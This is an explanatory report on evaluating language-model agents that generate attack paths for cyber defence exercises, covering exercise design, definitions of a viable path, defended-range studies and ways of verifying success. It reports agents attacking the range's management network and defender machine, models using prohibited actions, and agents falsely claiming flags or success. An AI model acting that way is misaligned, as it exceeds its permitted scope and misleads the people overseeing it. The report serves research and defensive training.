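# Evaluating whether language-model agents can find viable attack paths for cyber defence exercises

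## Cyber defence exercises and the attack paths they need

A cyber defence exercise is a training event in which teams defend a purpose-built computer network against a planned attack. The attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team. There are usually several blue teams, each with its own copy of the network. The exercise runs on a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines for training or testing, so the red team can use real techniques without harming anyone outside it. The organisers build the range, write the scenario, decide what the attackers will do and keep score.

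The core of the organisers' plan is an attack path, an ordered chain of steps from the attacker's starting point to a stated goal, with each step making the next one possible. Writing a good one takes time and skill. For a three-day exercise in Singapore in 2025, two paths took up to 30 person-months. So researchers have begun to ask whether language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could find such paths, and how to tell whether they had succeeded.

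### How an exercise runs

The best-known example is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised every year since 2010. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that the April 2026 edition involved more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, in 16 teams, against approximately 8,000 attacks over two days. The teams connect from their own countries. In the scenario, they are a rapid reaction force helping Berylia, a fictitious ally under sustained attack, and they have to solve legal and media problems as well as technical ones.

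*Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) divides a blue team's work at Locked Shields into four stages. The team hardens its systems before the attacks start, then watches for attacks and responds to them, reports what it has seen, and restores what it has lost. Each team looks after more than 140 hosts (machines on the network), from office computers to industrial control systems and 5G equipment. The organisers score how well the team held off the red team, how well it reported incidents, and whether its services stayed up. Without the score for uptime, a team's best strategy would be to disconnect everything. In 2025 the organisers redesigned the scoring to reward collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025).

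Singapore's Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) is smaller, but its 2025 edition provides the most direct evidence on machine-made attack paths. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber range, studied six blue teams at the exercise over three days. All six faced the same two human-written attack scenarios, one modelled on an advanced persistent threat (a patient, well-resourced intruder, typically a state) and the other on a criminal group. Each team also faced one scenario generated by software.

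A runbook is the red team's script. It sets out which machines the attackers will take, in what order and by what techniques, so that organisers can give several teams the same attack. The CIDeX runbooks were detailed enough for Tung and colleagues to count the hosts and techniques in each scenario from them. Fixing the attack in advance makes scores comparable between teams and lets the organisers check beforehand that every weakness the attack relies on is present. It also means that they know what happened when the exercise is over, so they can tell a blue team what it missed.

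A scripted attack path can fail because blue teams change their systems during the exercise. If the path depends on one flaw and a team fixes it while hardening its systems, the rest of the script is useless against that team, and the red team needs either another way in or some help from the organisers.

Much of the learning ought to happen in the review afterwards. At CIDeX 2025 the review took place the day after the exercise, in a session of "purple teaming", where attackers (red) and defenders (blue) go through the attack together. A defender who saw an odd login on the second day can find out there what it was and what it led to. This works only if a person can explain the attack step by step.

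### One path through three machines

An invented company has three machines. A web server runs the public site and is the only machine that outsiders can reach. A file server stores documents and accepts connections from the web server because the site publishes some of those documents. An account server holds every employee's account and password and accepts connections only from the file server. The attacker starts on the internet and wants control of the account server.

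The attacker scans the web server from outside and finds old software with a known flaw. An exploit, which is a method of turning such a flaw into access or control, gives the attacker a command line on the server. The attacker now has a foothold, meaning control of an account or command line on a machine, from which to take further steps. The attacker's account on the server can do little except run the website, but it can read the site's settings, including the password the site uses to log in to the file server. The attacker then logs in to the file server with that password. Using a foothold on one machine to gain control of another is called lateral movement.

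The attacker again has only an ordinary account on the file server. A second exploit, this time against a weakness in the file server, raises that account to administrator. The attacker can then read a login that a technician left in memory and use it to log in to the account server.

The attack relied on a chain of connections and leftover passwords on other machines, and didn't require a flaw in the account server itself. Weaknesses form an attack path only if the attacker can get from one to the next. If the company added a firewall rule that stopped the web server from reaching the file server, a scanning tool would still report all the same weaknesses, but the attacker would be stuck on the web server.

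The exercise trains the blue team to connect the separate traces this path would leave: a strange request in the web server's log, a login to the file server at an hour when the site publishes nothing, and activity on a technician's account while the technician is on holiday.

### Agents, scaffolds and what they know

An agent is a language model that issues commands through tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, passes its commands to a real terminal, returns the output, keeps notes when the record grows too long to reread, and sometimes divides the work among several copies of the model. The same model can do better or worse depending on the scaffold, so a test result applies to the two together. Tung and colleagues, for instance, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025,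 in both Cochise, a scaffold designed for attacks on networks of several machines, and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent.

How much information the agent starts with matters at least as much. An agent with black-box access has to discover the network from outside, as an intruder would, while one with white-box access has full information about the network and can get into all of it. In the invented company, a black-box agent can at first see only the web server, not the account server. A white-box agent can log in to all three machines, list the software on each, and test the exploit against the file server before anyone has broken into the web server. Being able to test the exploit this early changes the problem a good deal, because the agent can check the late steps of a path without first getting the early ones right.

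For someone attacking a stranger's network, white-box access would be an absurd advantage. Exercise organisers have it anyway, because the network is theirs.

### The CIDeX 2025 network

The network on which Tung and colleagues worked was the IT segment of CIDeX 2025, which leaves out industrial control equipment. It had 46 hosts:

| Kind of host | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Windows clients (the desktops that staff use) | 30 |
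| Windows servers | 7 |
| Network appliances | 5 |
| Linux servers | 4 |

The hosts sat in four compartments. The outermost was the DMZ (demilitarised zone), the part of a network that outsiders are meant to reach, and it included a web server. The others were an intranet, a compartment for ordinary users' desktops, and one for administrators' desktops. The compartments formed a tree, which generally leaves one route between any two of them, so an intruder can't go straight from the edge to whatever looks valuable.

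Two other features of the network affect what an attacker can do. It had a VPN gateway for staff to connect remotely, and it ran Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across a Windows network. Whoever controls Active Directory's central server, the domain controller, can usually control every Windows machine in the domain. This makes the domain controller a natural goal for an attack path. It plays the same role as the invented company's account server, on a larger scale.

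Forty-six hosts is a realistic size for a small organisation, though only about a third of what one blue team defends at Locked Shields. The number probably overstates the variety an attacker meets, since thirty of the hosts are desktops and organisers tend to make desktops from a common template. The compartments add more difficulty than the number of hosts. Many earlier tests of language-model attackers used a single host, or a flat network in which every machine can reach every other, so they did not require a path in the sense above.

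### Attacking, planning and playing live

Three questions about agents and exercises are easily confused: whether an agent can attack a network, whether it can plan an attack for organisers, and whether it can play the red team live against people trying to stop it. Showing that an agent can do one of these doesn't show that it can do the others.

Most evaluations measure *attacking*. They give an agent a goal on a range, usually with black-box access, and measure how far it gets. Reaching the goal once, by any route, counts as success. Cochise has been tested this way on Active Directory networks. Incalmo, which attacks networks of several hosts but chooses its actions from a hand-curated set, has also been tested this way. Tung and colleagues ran a similar test of Cochise and OpenHands on the CIDeX network. Tests with a larger range or a harder goal still measure only attacking.

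*Planning* instead has to produce a path that the organisers can write into a runbook, that will work again on the day, and that a blue team can learn from. The organisers can give the planner white-box access and several days, and a person can reject its bad ideas, so an agent that is a poor intruder could still be a useful planner. An agent might also reach the domain controller by a fluke that nobody can repeat or explain, which would be enough for an attacker but useless to an organiser. The evaluation relevant to planning is that of AEGIS, which Tung and colleagues built to generate attack paths for exercises. The older tools they review each do part of this job. AiCEF, for example, draws storylines from reports on real attackers, but doesn't produce a path that anyone can execute.

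*Playing live* requires abilities that neither of the other tasks needs. The red team has to notice when a defender has cut off its foothold and find another way in. It has to avoid detection while still leaving the trainees something to detect. It also has to keep to the timetable and stay inside the range. None of the evaluations above tests a language-model agent against defenders who watch and respond. AEGIS found its paths before the exercise, and the organisers then chose three of them for the blue teams to face, so the blue teams' reactions are evidence about the paths and not about how an agent plays live. Existing software that carries out attacks for exercises depends on people to supply the attacks it can use. CALDERA works from attacker profiles that someone configures by hand. Lore chooses its steps by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), but someone has to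 integrate each new exploit manually.

### AI in the exercises of 2026

Three large exercises in 2026 each took a different position on AI, and there is no public report of a language model writing the red team's attack path in any of them.

AI was part of Locked Shields in April, but it's hard to tell where it was used. CCDCOE, the organiser, credits academic and industry partners with bringing in advanced technologies, including AI, "across key components of the exercise", but doesn't name the components. Its notice on the previous year's edition listed "AI-driven narratives" among the new features, which seems to refer to the storyline rather than the intrusion. *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026), from NCIA, the NATO agency that led one of the teams, confirms use on the defending side and reports that the training was a chance to test new tools, including AI. A CCDCOE representative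 told the defence publisher Janes that the most novel lesson of the exercise was that language models are now "a massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence (quoted in Rozouvan, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026). The representative is well placed to judge, but this is an opinion given without a measurement.

Crossed Swords, which the same centre organises, went further in November. Unlike Locked Shields, it trains attackers as well as defenders, along with the military headquarters that direct them. According to OpenAI's statement of 17 November, reported in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, a new part of that year's training had trainees build their own AI agents for cyber operations, use them and evaluate the results. The trainees used models from Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving security tools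 to authorised defenders. Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) adds that participants worked alongside the agents as operators, with attention to human oversight.

As the supplier, OpenAI has an interest in the story. The organiser's notice of 2 November, on the CCDCOE website, announces the start of the exercise under a headline about cyber operations and multi-domain coordination, and its opening lines don't mention AI. However, on 3 November, two weeks before OpenAI's statement, *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the use of agents and Daybreak, so it seems safe to believe that the agents were there. Neither Yeni Şafak nor Sky TG24 gives a figure for how well they did.

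The year before, Crossed Swords had tried AI on military staff planning, which has little to do with attack paths. In *Exercise Crossed Swords*, Dall and Hladky (2025), who directed that edition, describe headquarters staff working through NATO's planning procedure first without AI and then with it. The models were openly available, ran on a modest server and could refer to the exercise documents. Dall and Hladky found that the models produced in seconds what would have taken hours to compile, but that checking the results for errors and gaps took an expert. Because the trainees did the AI round second, any comparison of the two rounds mixes the effect of the models with that of practice. The output was staff work about a fictional conflict, and nobody had to test it against a machine.

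Cyber Coalition, NATO's own large exercise, did not use AI in 2026. Some 1,800 people from 29 member states and five partners took part over seven days, most of them connecting remotely to a range in Tallinn. "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise," Alan Sewell, one of its lead planners, told The Irish Times (2026), which attributed the decision to security and ethical concerns. The evidence is a planner's statement to a newspaper, not a published NATO policy.

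## What makes an attack path viable

Tung and colleagues conclude that a language-model tool with white-box access can create viable attack paths for an exercise. Their evidence is a path that AEGIS generated and then carried out on the CIDeX network, going through several machines to the domain controller. This is stronger evidence than a diagram of an untried path, but weaker than a record of the same path working ten times out of ten, or working while a blue team tried to stop it. People could reasonably call any of these paths viable, so it matters what evidence supports the claim.

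### Footholds, steps and connections

Tung and colleagues define a path in terms of footholds. A foothold in their definition is a machine plus a level of control over it, either ordinary or privileged (administrator). The state of an attack is the set of footholds that the attacker holds at a given moment. At the start, it contains only the attacker's own machine, outside the network. Each available step has four parts:

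- the footholds that the attacker must already hold
- the connections that the step needs, each with a machine, a port (a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections) and a direction
- the footholds that the step adds if it succeeds
- a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to succeed

The direction of traffic matters because some exploits need the target to connect back to the attacker, and many firewalls allow traffic only one way.

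A successful step adds new footholds to the state, which is the set of footholds the attacker has, and a failed step leaves the state unchanged. If s₀ is the starting state and step i adds the footholds rᵢ, then sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ ∪ rᵢ. A sequence of steps is a path to the goal if the attacker has the required footholds and connections at every step and the final state includes the goal.

The invented company's path looks like this:

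| Step | Foothold required | Connection required | Foothold added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit the web server's old software | Attacker's own machine | Internet to web server | Web server, ordinary |
| Log in with the website's password | Web server, ordinary | Web server to file server | File server, ordinary |
| Exploit the weakness in the file server | File server, ordinary | None | File server, administrator |
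| Log in with the technician's account | File server, administrator | File server to account server | Account server, administrator |

In these terms, the firewall rule that would leave the attacker stuck on the web server deletes one entry from the third column.

The definition doesn't cover the password that the second step of this path needs, because a password isn't a foothold. AEGIS works around this with a separate routine that tries the passwords it has found on every service it can reach. Tung and colleagues say that a richer state should include credentials, permissions and trust relationships. In *Bounty Hunter*, Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025) describe software that plans attacks for CALDERA. Its state is a set of pieces of information, such as the name of a domain controller or an administrator's password, and an action is possible when every piece it needs is in the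 set. This handles passwords without a separate routine, but someone has to write down what each action needs and what it yields.

Both definitions also assume that the attacker never loses a foothold. That's a fair description of an undefended network, but a defender can remove a foothold by changing a password or disconnecting a machine, and neither definition has a step for that.

### Attack graphs

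Researchers were drawing attack paths long before language models could look for them. An attack graph combines the steps available on a network into one diagram, so that every route from the attacker's starting point to the goal is a path through it. In the example in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), each box is a single action by the intruder, and a path from the top of the graph to the bottom is one attack scenario. Tung and colleagues take MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel presented in 2005, as their example. It derives what an attacker could reach by applying logical rules to a list of known vulnerabilities and a description of the network, without running any exploits.

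In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) checked MulVAL's predictions against real attackers. They gave it vulnerability scan results and the layout of eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines in total. Two teams then spent two days trying to break in and reported which machines they had compromised. The teams compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for those it had marked as possible.

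The two kinds of error here don't deserve equal weight. A machine that MulVAL marked as possible to compromise may have survived because the attackers ran out of time or never tried it. But if MulVAL marked a machine as impossible to compromise and the attackers took it, the prediction was wrong. Sommestad and Sandström attributed the errors mainly to the scanner's inaccuracy and the way MulVAL interpreted the vulnerability data. They tested one tool with one scanner, more than ten years ago. Still, any method that reasons from a list of weaknesses inherits the list's mistakes, so it can include paths that don't work and miss paths that do, such as one that relies on a password in a settings file that nobody listed.

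### Six senses of "viable"

| Sense | Evidence needed | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible on paper | A list of weaknesses and a map of connections | Nothing in the data rules the path out |
| Each step works alone | A test of every step on its target | The weaknesses are real on this network |
| The chain runs once | One complete run from start to goal | The path exists |
| The chain runs repeatedly | Many runs from the same starting condition | The path works at about this rate |
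| It survives defence | Runs against security software or people who respond | The path works against that defence |
| It suits the exercise | The organisers' judgement of its scope, difficulty and traces | The organisers can train a blue team with it |

Testing each step alone removes the scanner's mistakes, because the exploit has to work on the actual machine. AEGIS runs these tests from a machine in the same compartment as the target, so that a firewall between compartments can't block a working exploit. For an exploit that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's, the test supplies the ordinary account. This is a sensible way to check whether an exploit works, but it gives the attacker footholds and connections that it would have to obtain for itself when following a full attack path.

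In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build test networks by joining environments that each contain one vulnerability. They describe two ways in which steps that work individually can fail when chained together. Sometimes a step doesn't give the attacker the ability that the next one needs. For instance, being able to read files on a machine doesn't help if the next exploit requires running commands there. In other cases the attacker has the ability, but the exploit fails when launched from the compromised machine, because a firewall blocks the target from connecting back or the machine lacks a tool. A planner can catch missing abilities before the network is run, but some of the second kind of failure appear only when the machines are running together. Even after filtering out known conflicts, Jiang and colleagues could complete only 62.4% of their candidate chains from end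 to end.

A complete run proves that the steps of an attack path work together on that network, however many earlier runs failed. Tung and colleagues showed their path to be viable in this sense. Three blue teams later faced the same path as an exercise scenario, which suggests that people could repeat it but isn't evidence of how often an agent could.

To measure a success rate, the tester has to start each run from the same condition. Otherwise the second run might succeed because the first left a machine easier to break into. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson (2026) ran 283 six-hour tests of scripted attack tools. Before each test, they restored all the machines from saved copies and checked that the machines were working.

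The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts how often language-model agents reach the goal on its ranges. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Both ranges count as solved if one complete run is enough, but the agent failed most of its attempts at the second. These figures measure how reliably an agent reaches the goal when it starts afresh each time. An organiser would also want to know how reliably one particular path works, which can differ a lot from the agent's success rate on a network with many routes to the goal.

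The last row of the table sets a different requirement from the row above it, not just a stricter one. A path can suit an exercise even though a good blue team would stop it halfway. Organisers may want it for that reason, and might have no use for a path that no blue team could stop.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose the first three steps in the invented company succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the others, the attacker becomes administrator of the file server with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The path therefore fails about 35% of the time, even though no single step fails more than 20% of the time.

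With these numbers, the path is easy to demonstrate but unreliable. In five attempts, it would work at least once with probability 1 − 0.352⁵, or about 99.5%. If organisers instead ran it once against each of six blue teams, the number at CIDeX 2025, it would work against all six with probability 0.648⁶, or about 7%.

Steps on one network are often not independent, because they share causes. Staff may have set up all the desktops from one template, or an administrator may have used the same password in several places. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) describe a network of 30 hosts on which ten web servers had the same flaw and the same default password. Once an attack had worked on one of them, it could be expected to work on the next. The agent is a shared cause too. If it misreads the output of a tool at one step, it may well misread it at the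 next.

With this kind of correlation, the chain's probability can only vary between 0.6 and 0.8, as long as each step succeeds at its stated rate. It is 0.6 if no two steps ever fail in the same run, and 0.8 if the first and third steps fail only in runs where the second would have failed anyway.

A step's success rate can change when it becomes part of a path. Suppose a login to the file server works 80% of the time from a test machine beside it, but the path makes that login from the web server, where a firewall blocks it. The step's probability of success in the path is then zero, and so is the path's. For a three-step path, the probability of success is always the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given that the first has succeeded, times the probability of the third given that both have succeeded. Testing each step alone can't provide the second and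 third of those numbers.

In AEGIS, a language model assigns each exploit a confidence score after the exploit has passed its test. AEGIS reasonably uses these scores to guide its search, but they aren't measured rates, so multiplying them doesn't give a success rate.

### Attachments, lucky runs and forbidden routes

Some attack paths begin with an employee opening an email attachment. AEGIS can produce the attachment, and a human operator then plays the victim and opens it. The step's probability in the exercise is therefore 1, whatever it would be in a real office. A test of the path can show what happens after someone opens the file, but not whether the message would have fooled anyone. Organisers can accept this limitation because they write the story and can decide that an employee was careless.

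Other researchers have handled the victim differently. When Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues reproduced a known group's campaign, they replaced its phishing email with password guessing. This removed the need for a victim but changed the attack path. Holm and Helgeson's range had software users that opened files and browsed the web. A software user that opened every attachment would be equivalent to the human operator, with less work for the staff.

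One successful run in five shows that a path exists, which may be enough for planning, depending on why the other four runs failed. If the agent gave up early or followed a bad idea, the organisers can turn the successful run into a script, which may work nearly every time. But if all five runs took the same steps and the exploit crashed its target in four of them, the path itself is unreliable and the script will be too. The success rate alone can't be used to distinguish these cases. It is also very imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for one success in five attempts runs from about 0.5% to 72%.

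Organisers need attacks that they can repeat exactly, but they also need variety, since defenders would recognise a scenario they had already seen. Bounty Hunter offers both: it can pick its actions at random, weighted by their value, and it repeats the same choices when given the same seed (a number that fixes the random choices).

The organisers use their own management network to start, reset and watch the machines. An attack path through it isn't viable for an exercise, even if it is short and works every time, because the organisation in the story has no such network and the blue team has no way to defend it.

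Agents do look for such routes. In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, attacking agents that were blocked by defenders widened their attack to the platform running the range, its management network and the defender's machine. The researchers had to write explicit limits into the instructions. Tung and colleagues also set limits in their trial of Cochise and OpenHands, declaring certain addresses and the monitoring software out of bounds and banning password guessing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that all five models in a set of AISI cyber tests used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions.

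The formal definition can accommodate this if the organisers remove the forbidden connections from the list, even though those connections exist physically or virtually. They have to do this deliberately, because a network's name doesn't show whether attacking it is allowed. In one network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, the fictional company had its own management network and monitoring system, with default passwords left in place as part of the scenario. Attacking that monitoring system was within the rules.

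### Paths that leave no traces

In an exercise, the blue team learns by finding the traces of an attack and connecting them. A path that leaves no traces would therefore be nearly useless for an exercise, although it would be ideal for an intruder.

AEGIS couldn't produce attack files that evade security software when it had only general prompts. It needed what Tung and colleagues call minimal human guidance. They suggest this was because AEGIS got no feedback on whether anything had detected its files, and because there is little public documentation of evasion techniques. This is a serious gap in any claim that AEGIS's paths survive defences. It matters less for an exercise, because the organisers choose the security software and want some of the attack to be visible. But they still can't ignore evasion, because if antivirus software deletes the first file, the blue team gets one alert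 and no attack to investigate. Tung and colleagues recognise that the early scanning phase of an exercise attack has to balance stealth against leaving blue teams something to analyse, but they left that problem outside their study.

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues let the user set the balance. They run an action in a test environment and give it a detectability score, d, based on the log entries and alerts it produces. Their planner then values the action at f × dʷ, where f is its value for reaching the goal and w is a weight the user chooses. In their example, two ways to collect information about a Windows domain both have an f of 401. One uses a well-known attack script and has a d of 2, and the other uses only tools that come with Windows and has a d of 1.27. If w is 1, the values are 802 and about 509, so the planner chooses the script. If w is −1, they are about 201 and 316, so it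 chooses the quieter method. The test network had Microsoft's antivirus software switched off, so the example doesn't show whether either method would get past a working defence.

Counting alerts isn't enough to tell whether a blue team could follow an attack path. Holm and Helgeson used monitoring that recorded threats without blocking them, which lets a tester measure detection and still see how far the attack would have gone. The tool Lore compromised 53 of the 55 available machines on average and set off about 10,000 high-severity alerts per test. Another tool, Deep Exploit, set off about 9,700 but compromised no machines, so a blue team would have had thousands of alerts to read but no path to find.

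Monitoring tools can also miss an agent's activity. In July 2026, AISI reported on agents that it had run in a staging environment with the same defences as its production systems. One basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. The traces that a path leaves for a blue team therefore depend partly on the team's monitoring tools, and organisers have to check the path with those tools running.

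### Testing without defenders

AISI describes its ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks" on which the attacker already has initial access. The case for testing agents this way is that it isolates their attacking skill. No defender can have caused an agent's failure, and a weaker defence can't explain why a newer model does better on the same range. Defenders also vary from day to day, so testing against them takes many more runs to get a clear result.

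I think this argument is right about live defenders but goes too far if it excludes defences altogether. A tester can install the same antivirus software and monitoring on every copy of a range, which keeps conditions as constant as they would be on an undefended network. Avoiding detection is also part of an attacker's skill, and an undefended range gives an agent no reason to try. AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would stop being hard enough to separate the most capable models. In July it acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that agents were not penalised for triggering alerts. It plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

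The main objection is that a test on an undefended network overstates how viable a path is, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how much. They ran an attacker built on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, on the same networks with and without defending agents. The attacker had an hour to collect flags, which are pieces of text that prove access to a machine:

| Defence | Flags taken, 6 hosts | Flags taken, 30 hosts |
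| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent, on one host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all hosts | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one host achieved little because the attacker could usually go through another machine with the same flaw. On the larger network, the defenders held the attacker to zero flags by making every server unreachable, which the study did not penalise because it scored only the flags. A blue team that did this at Locked Shields would lose the points awarded for keeping services running.

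The same researchers then used two professional exercise networks, where the defender got full documentation, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. On a simulated technology company's network, the attacker took over 11 hosts in about four hours with no defender. Against a defender built on the same model, it took over 6 hosts in about twelve hours and still gained control of the domain. The defender had changed the employees' passwords but left the monitoring system with its default login, so the attacker logged in to it and read the new passwords from the logs. With a smaller model defending, the attacker took over 11 hosts, the same number as with no defender.

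The other network represented a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker eventually took 16 hosts there without a defender and none with one, but the comparison is imperfect because the runs differed in length. The undefended attack took about 48 hours over several sessions, and the first session, of about four hours, yielded only three hosts. The researchers stopped the defended runs after about seven and five hours, when the attacker was no longer making progress. In the shorter run, the smaller model was defending, and it had put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure in that run mainly to existing protections, such as strong passwords. The researchers also ran each combination of network and defender only once.

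So the objection holds, but no standard discount applies to results from undefended networks, because the attacker lost everything in some cases and nothing in others, depending on the network and the defender.

An attacker can also continue after a defence breaks its path. When the defender changed passwords on the technology company's network, the attacker had to find a new way to the domain, and did. A red team working from a fixed runbook may not have that option. Testing the path instead of the attacker requires keeping the attack the same and changing only the defence. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates defences this way. It runs a scripted attack, changes the network, and runs the identical attack again. It also checks that ordinary connections still work, so disconnecting everything doesn't count as a success. Of the changes its language-model agents proposed,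 46.7% set the attack back and passed that check. The method deliberately excludes attackers who adapt, which would be a weakness in a study of intruders but closely resembles an exercise with a fixed script.

Organisers should start with an undefended run, since it's the easiest way to discover that a path doesn't work at all. They could then list the changes a competent blue team is likely to make while hardening its systems, apply them one at a time, and replay the path after each. If a routine change such as a new password stops the attack at the first step, the path needs an alternative there, even if it has worked many times on the unchanged network.

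## How to check that an attack path worked

Each time organisers replay an attack path, testers need a verifier, which is a way to check whether a step or goal succeeded without relying on the agent's own report. Agents sometimes report successes that never happened, such as saying they control the account server when they don't.

Any check of whether an attack worked can pass a run in which the attack failed (a false success) or miss one in which it worked (a missed success). False successes are usually worse for an exercise, since the organisers may not find out until the red team gets stuck in front of the blue teams. With a missed success, they only lose a path they could have used.

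| Method | What a pass establishes | Source of false successes | Source of missed successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own report | The agent claims success | The agent misreads output or invents a result | The agent doesn't notice what it has obtained |
| Expert reading of the log | A specialist finds the recorded attack convincing | The log leaves out something important | The expert doesn't recognise an unusual route |
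| Agreement with an expert's graph | Two descriptions of an attack are similar | Both include a step that doesn't work | The agent's route works but the expert didn't draw it |
| Secret planted on the target | The secret reached the agent | The agent found the secret without an attack | The agent controls the machine but never finds the secret |
| Check from outside the machine | A particular change happened on the machine | Something other than the attack made the change | The attack works but the agent doesn't make the change |
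| Language model as judge | A model finds the evidence convincing | The judge accepts weak evidence | The judge rejects good evidence |

### What agents claim and what experts read

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source systems for automated penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses). Eight of the 13 claimed an incorrect flag on at least one challenge. Some mistook encoded text for the flag. Switching to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, didn't eliminate the problem. A false claim can also end a run early when it might have gone on to succeed.

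Models sometimes falsely report success even when there is no output they could have misread. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that said its script had "successfully reconstructed the flag" when the flag was invalid.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tested an attacking agent called ARTEX on systems where the researchers had planted fake secrets as lures. In 55 of 110 valid runs, the value that the test software extracted was a fake. ARTEX reported the fake as a genuine finding in 30 of those runs, including 20 in which it had no working exploit. In another 18, the value appeared in the output of ARTEX's tools but ARTEX never recorded it. In the other seven, it recorded the value but questioned it. In one run, ARTEX concluded that a leaked password was a decoy because the login failed, but still reported a planted key from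 the same file as real. These systems were full of traps, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents are wrong on an ordinary range.

An expert who reads the full log can catch most of this, and can also explain how the attack worked, which organisers need for the review afterwards. But reading logs takes a long time. More than 15 researchers spent four months going through the roughly 1,500 logs that Peng and colleagues collected. Expert reading is practical for the three or four paths an exercise will use, but not for every attempt an agent makes while looking for them.

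### Agreement with an expert's graph

Evaluators can use less of experts' time by having them draw the attack once and comparing the model's version with theirs. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a separate study from their work on defended networks, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this for a system called G-CTR (Generative Cut-the-Rope). G-CTR gives a language model the log of a penetration test and has it draw an attack graph. It then uses game theory to work out which routes an attacker should favour and where a defender should look. It summarises these results in a short digest that goes into the attacking agent's instructions.

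The researchers had five models draw graphs for five real exercises, then compared those graphs with ones drawn by hired professionals. They report that the models found 70–90% of the key nodes in the professionals' graphs. The models took under a minute per graph, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for the professionals.

This is useful for summarising logs, but it doesn't show that a path works, because nobody carried out an attack by following the graphs. The model and the expert both described a test that had already taken place, so their agreement shows that the model read the log much as the expert did.

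Node agreement can also be high when the path is broken. The path through the invented company has five nodes: the attacker's machine, the web server, ordinary access to the file server, administrator access to the file server, and the account server. A graph that leaves out administrator access matches 80% of the nodes but lacks the step that makes the final login possible. A graph with all five nodes scores 100% even if the firewall blocks one of its connections. Conversely, a graph of a working but completely different route might match only the first and last nodes.

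In one of the study's exercises, GPT-4o drew six nodes to the expert's seven but failed to identify the vulnerability that the exercise was about. In another, it drew four nodes to the expert's nine, so the 70–90% range can't describe every graph unless the calculation leaves out some of the expert's nodes.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did run a test of execution, but it was a separate one. An agent had up to 40 minutes to obtain a flag on a range built around a well-known flaw from 2014. Over 44 runs, the results were:

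| Guidance | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Digest written by fixed rules | 3 of 15 | 20.0% |
| Digest written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% |

The study's headline result is that success rose from 20.0% with one kind of digest to 42.9% with a model-written one. Without any guidance, the agent succeeded 13.3% of the time. The samples are small, however. If the two digests were equally good, a gap at least this big would still occur about a quarter of the time by Fisher's exact test. The corresponding figure for the model-written digest against no guidance is about 11%. The result is promising, but it concerns how well an agent attacks one target with advice, and it doesn't validate the graphs from the five exercises.

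### Secrets planted on the target

A flag is the most common verifier in tests of attacking agents. The tester puts it where only a successful attacker should be able to read it, and the run passes if the agent produces it. In *Mako* (2026), which describes an agent for attacking websites, the researchers' software generates a new random flag each time they build a target, so the agent can't have memorised it. The software ignores the agent's claims and searches everything the agent's tools return for the flag, so it also detects when an agent obtains the flag without noticing.

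A correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,056 flags that agents had recovered on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks. They reconstructed each run from its log, found where the flag first appeared, and checked whether the agent had attacked the target before that point.

The logs showed an executed attack behind 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, the logs showed no attack, but human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Counting only the flags with an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%.

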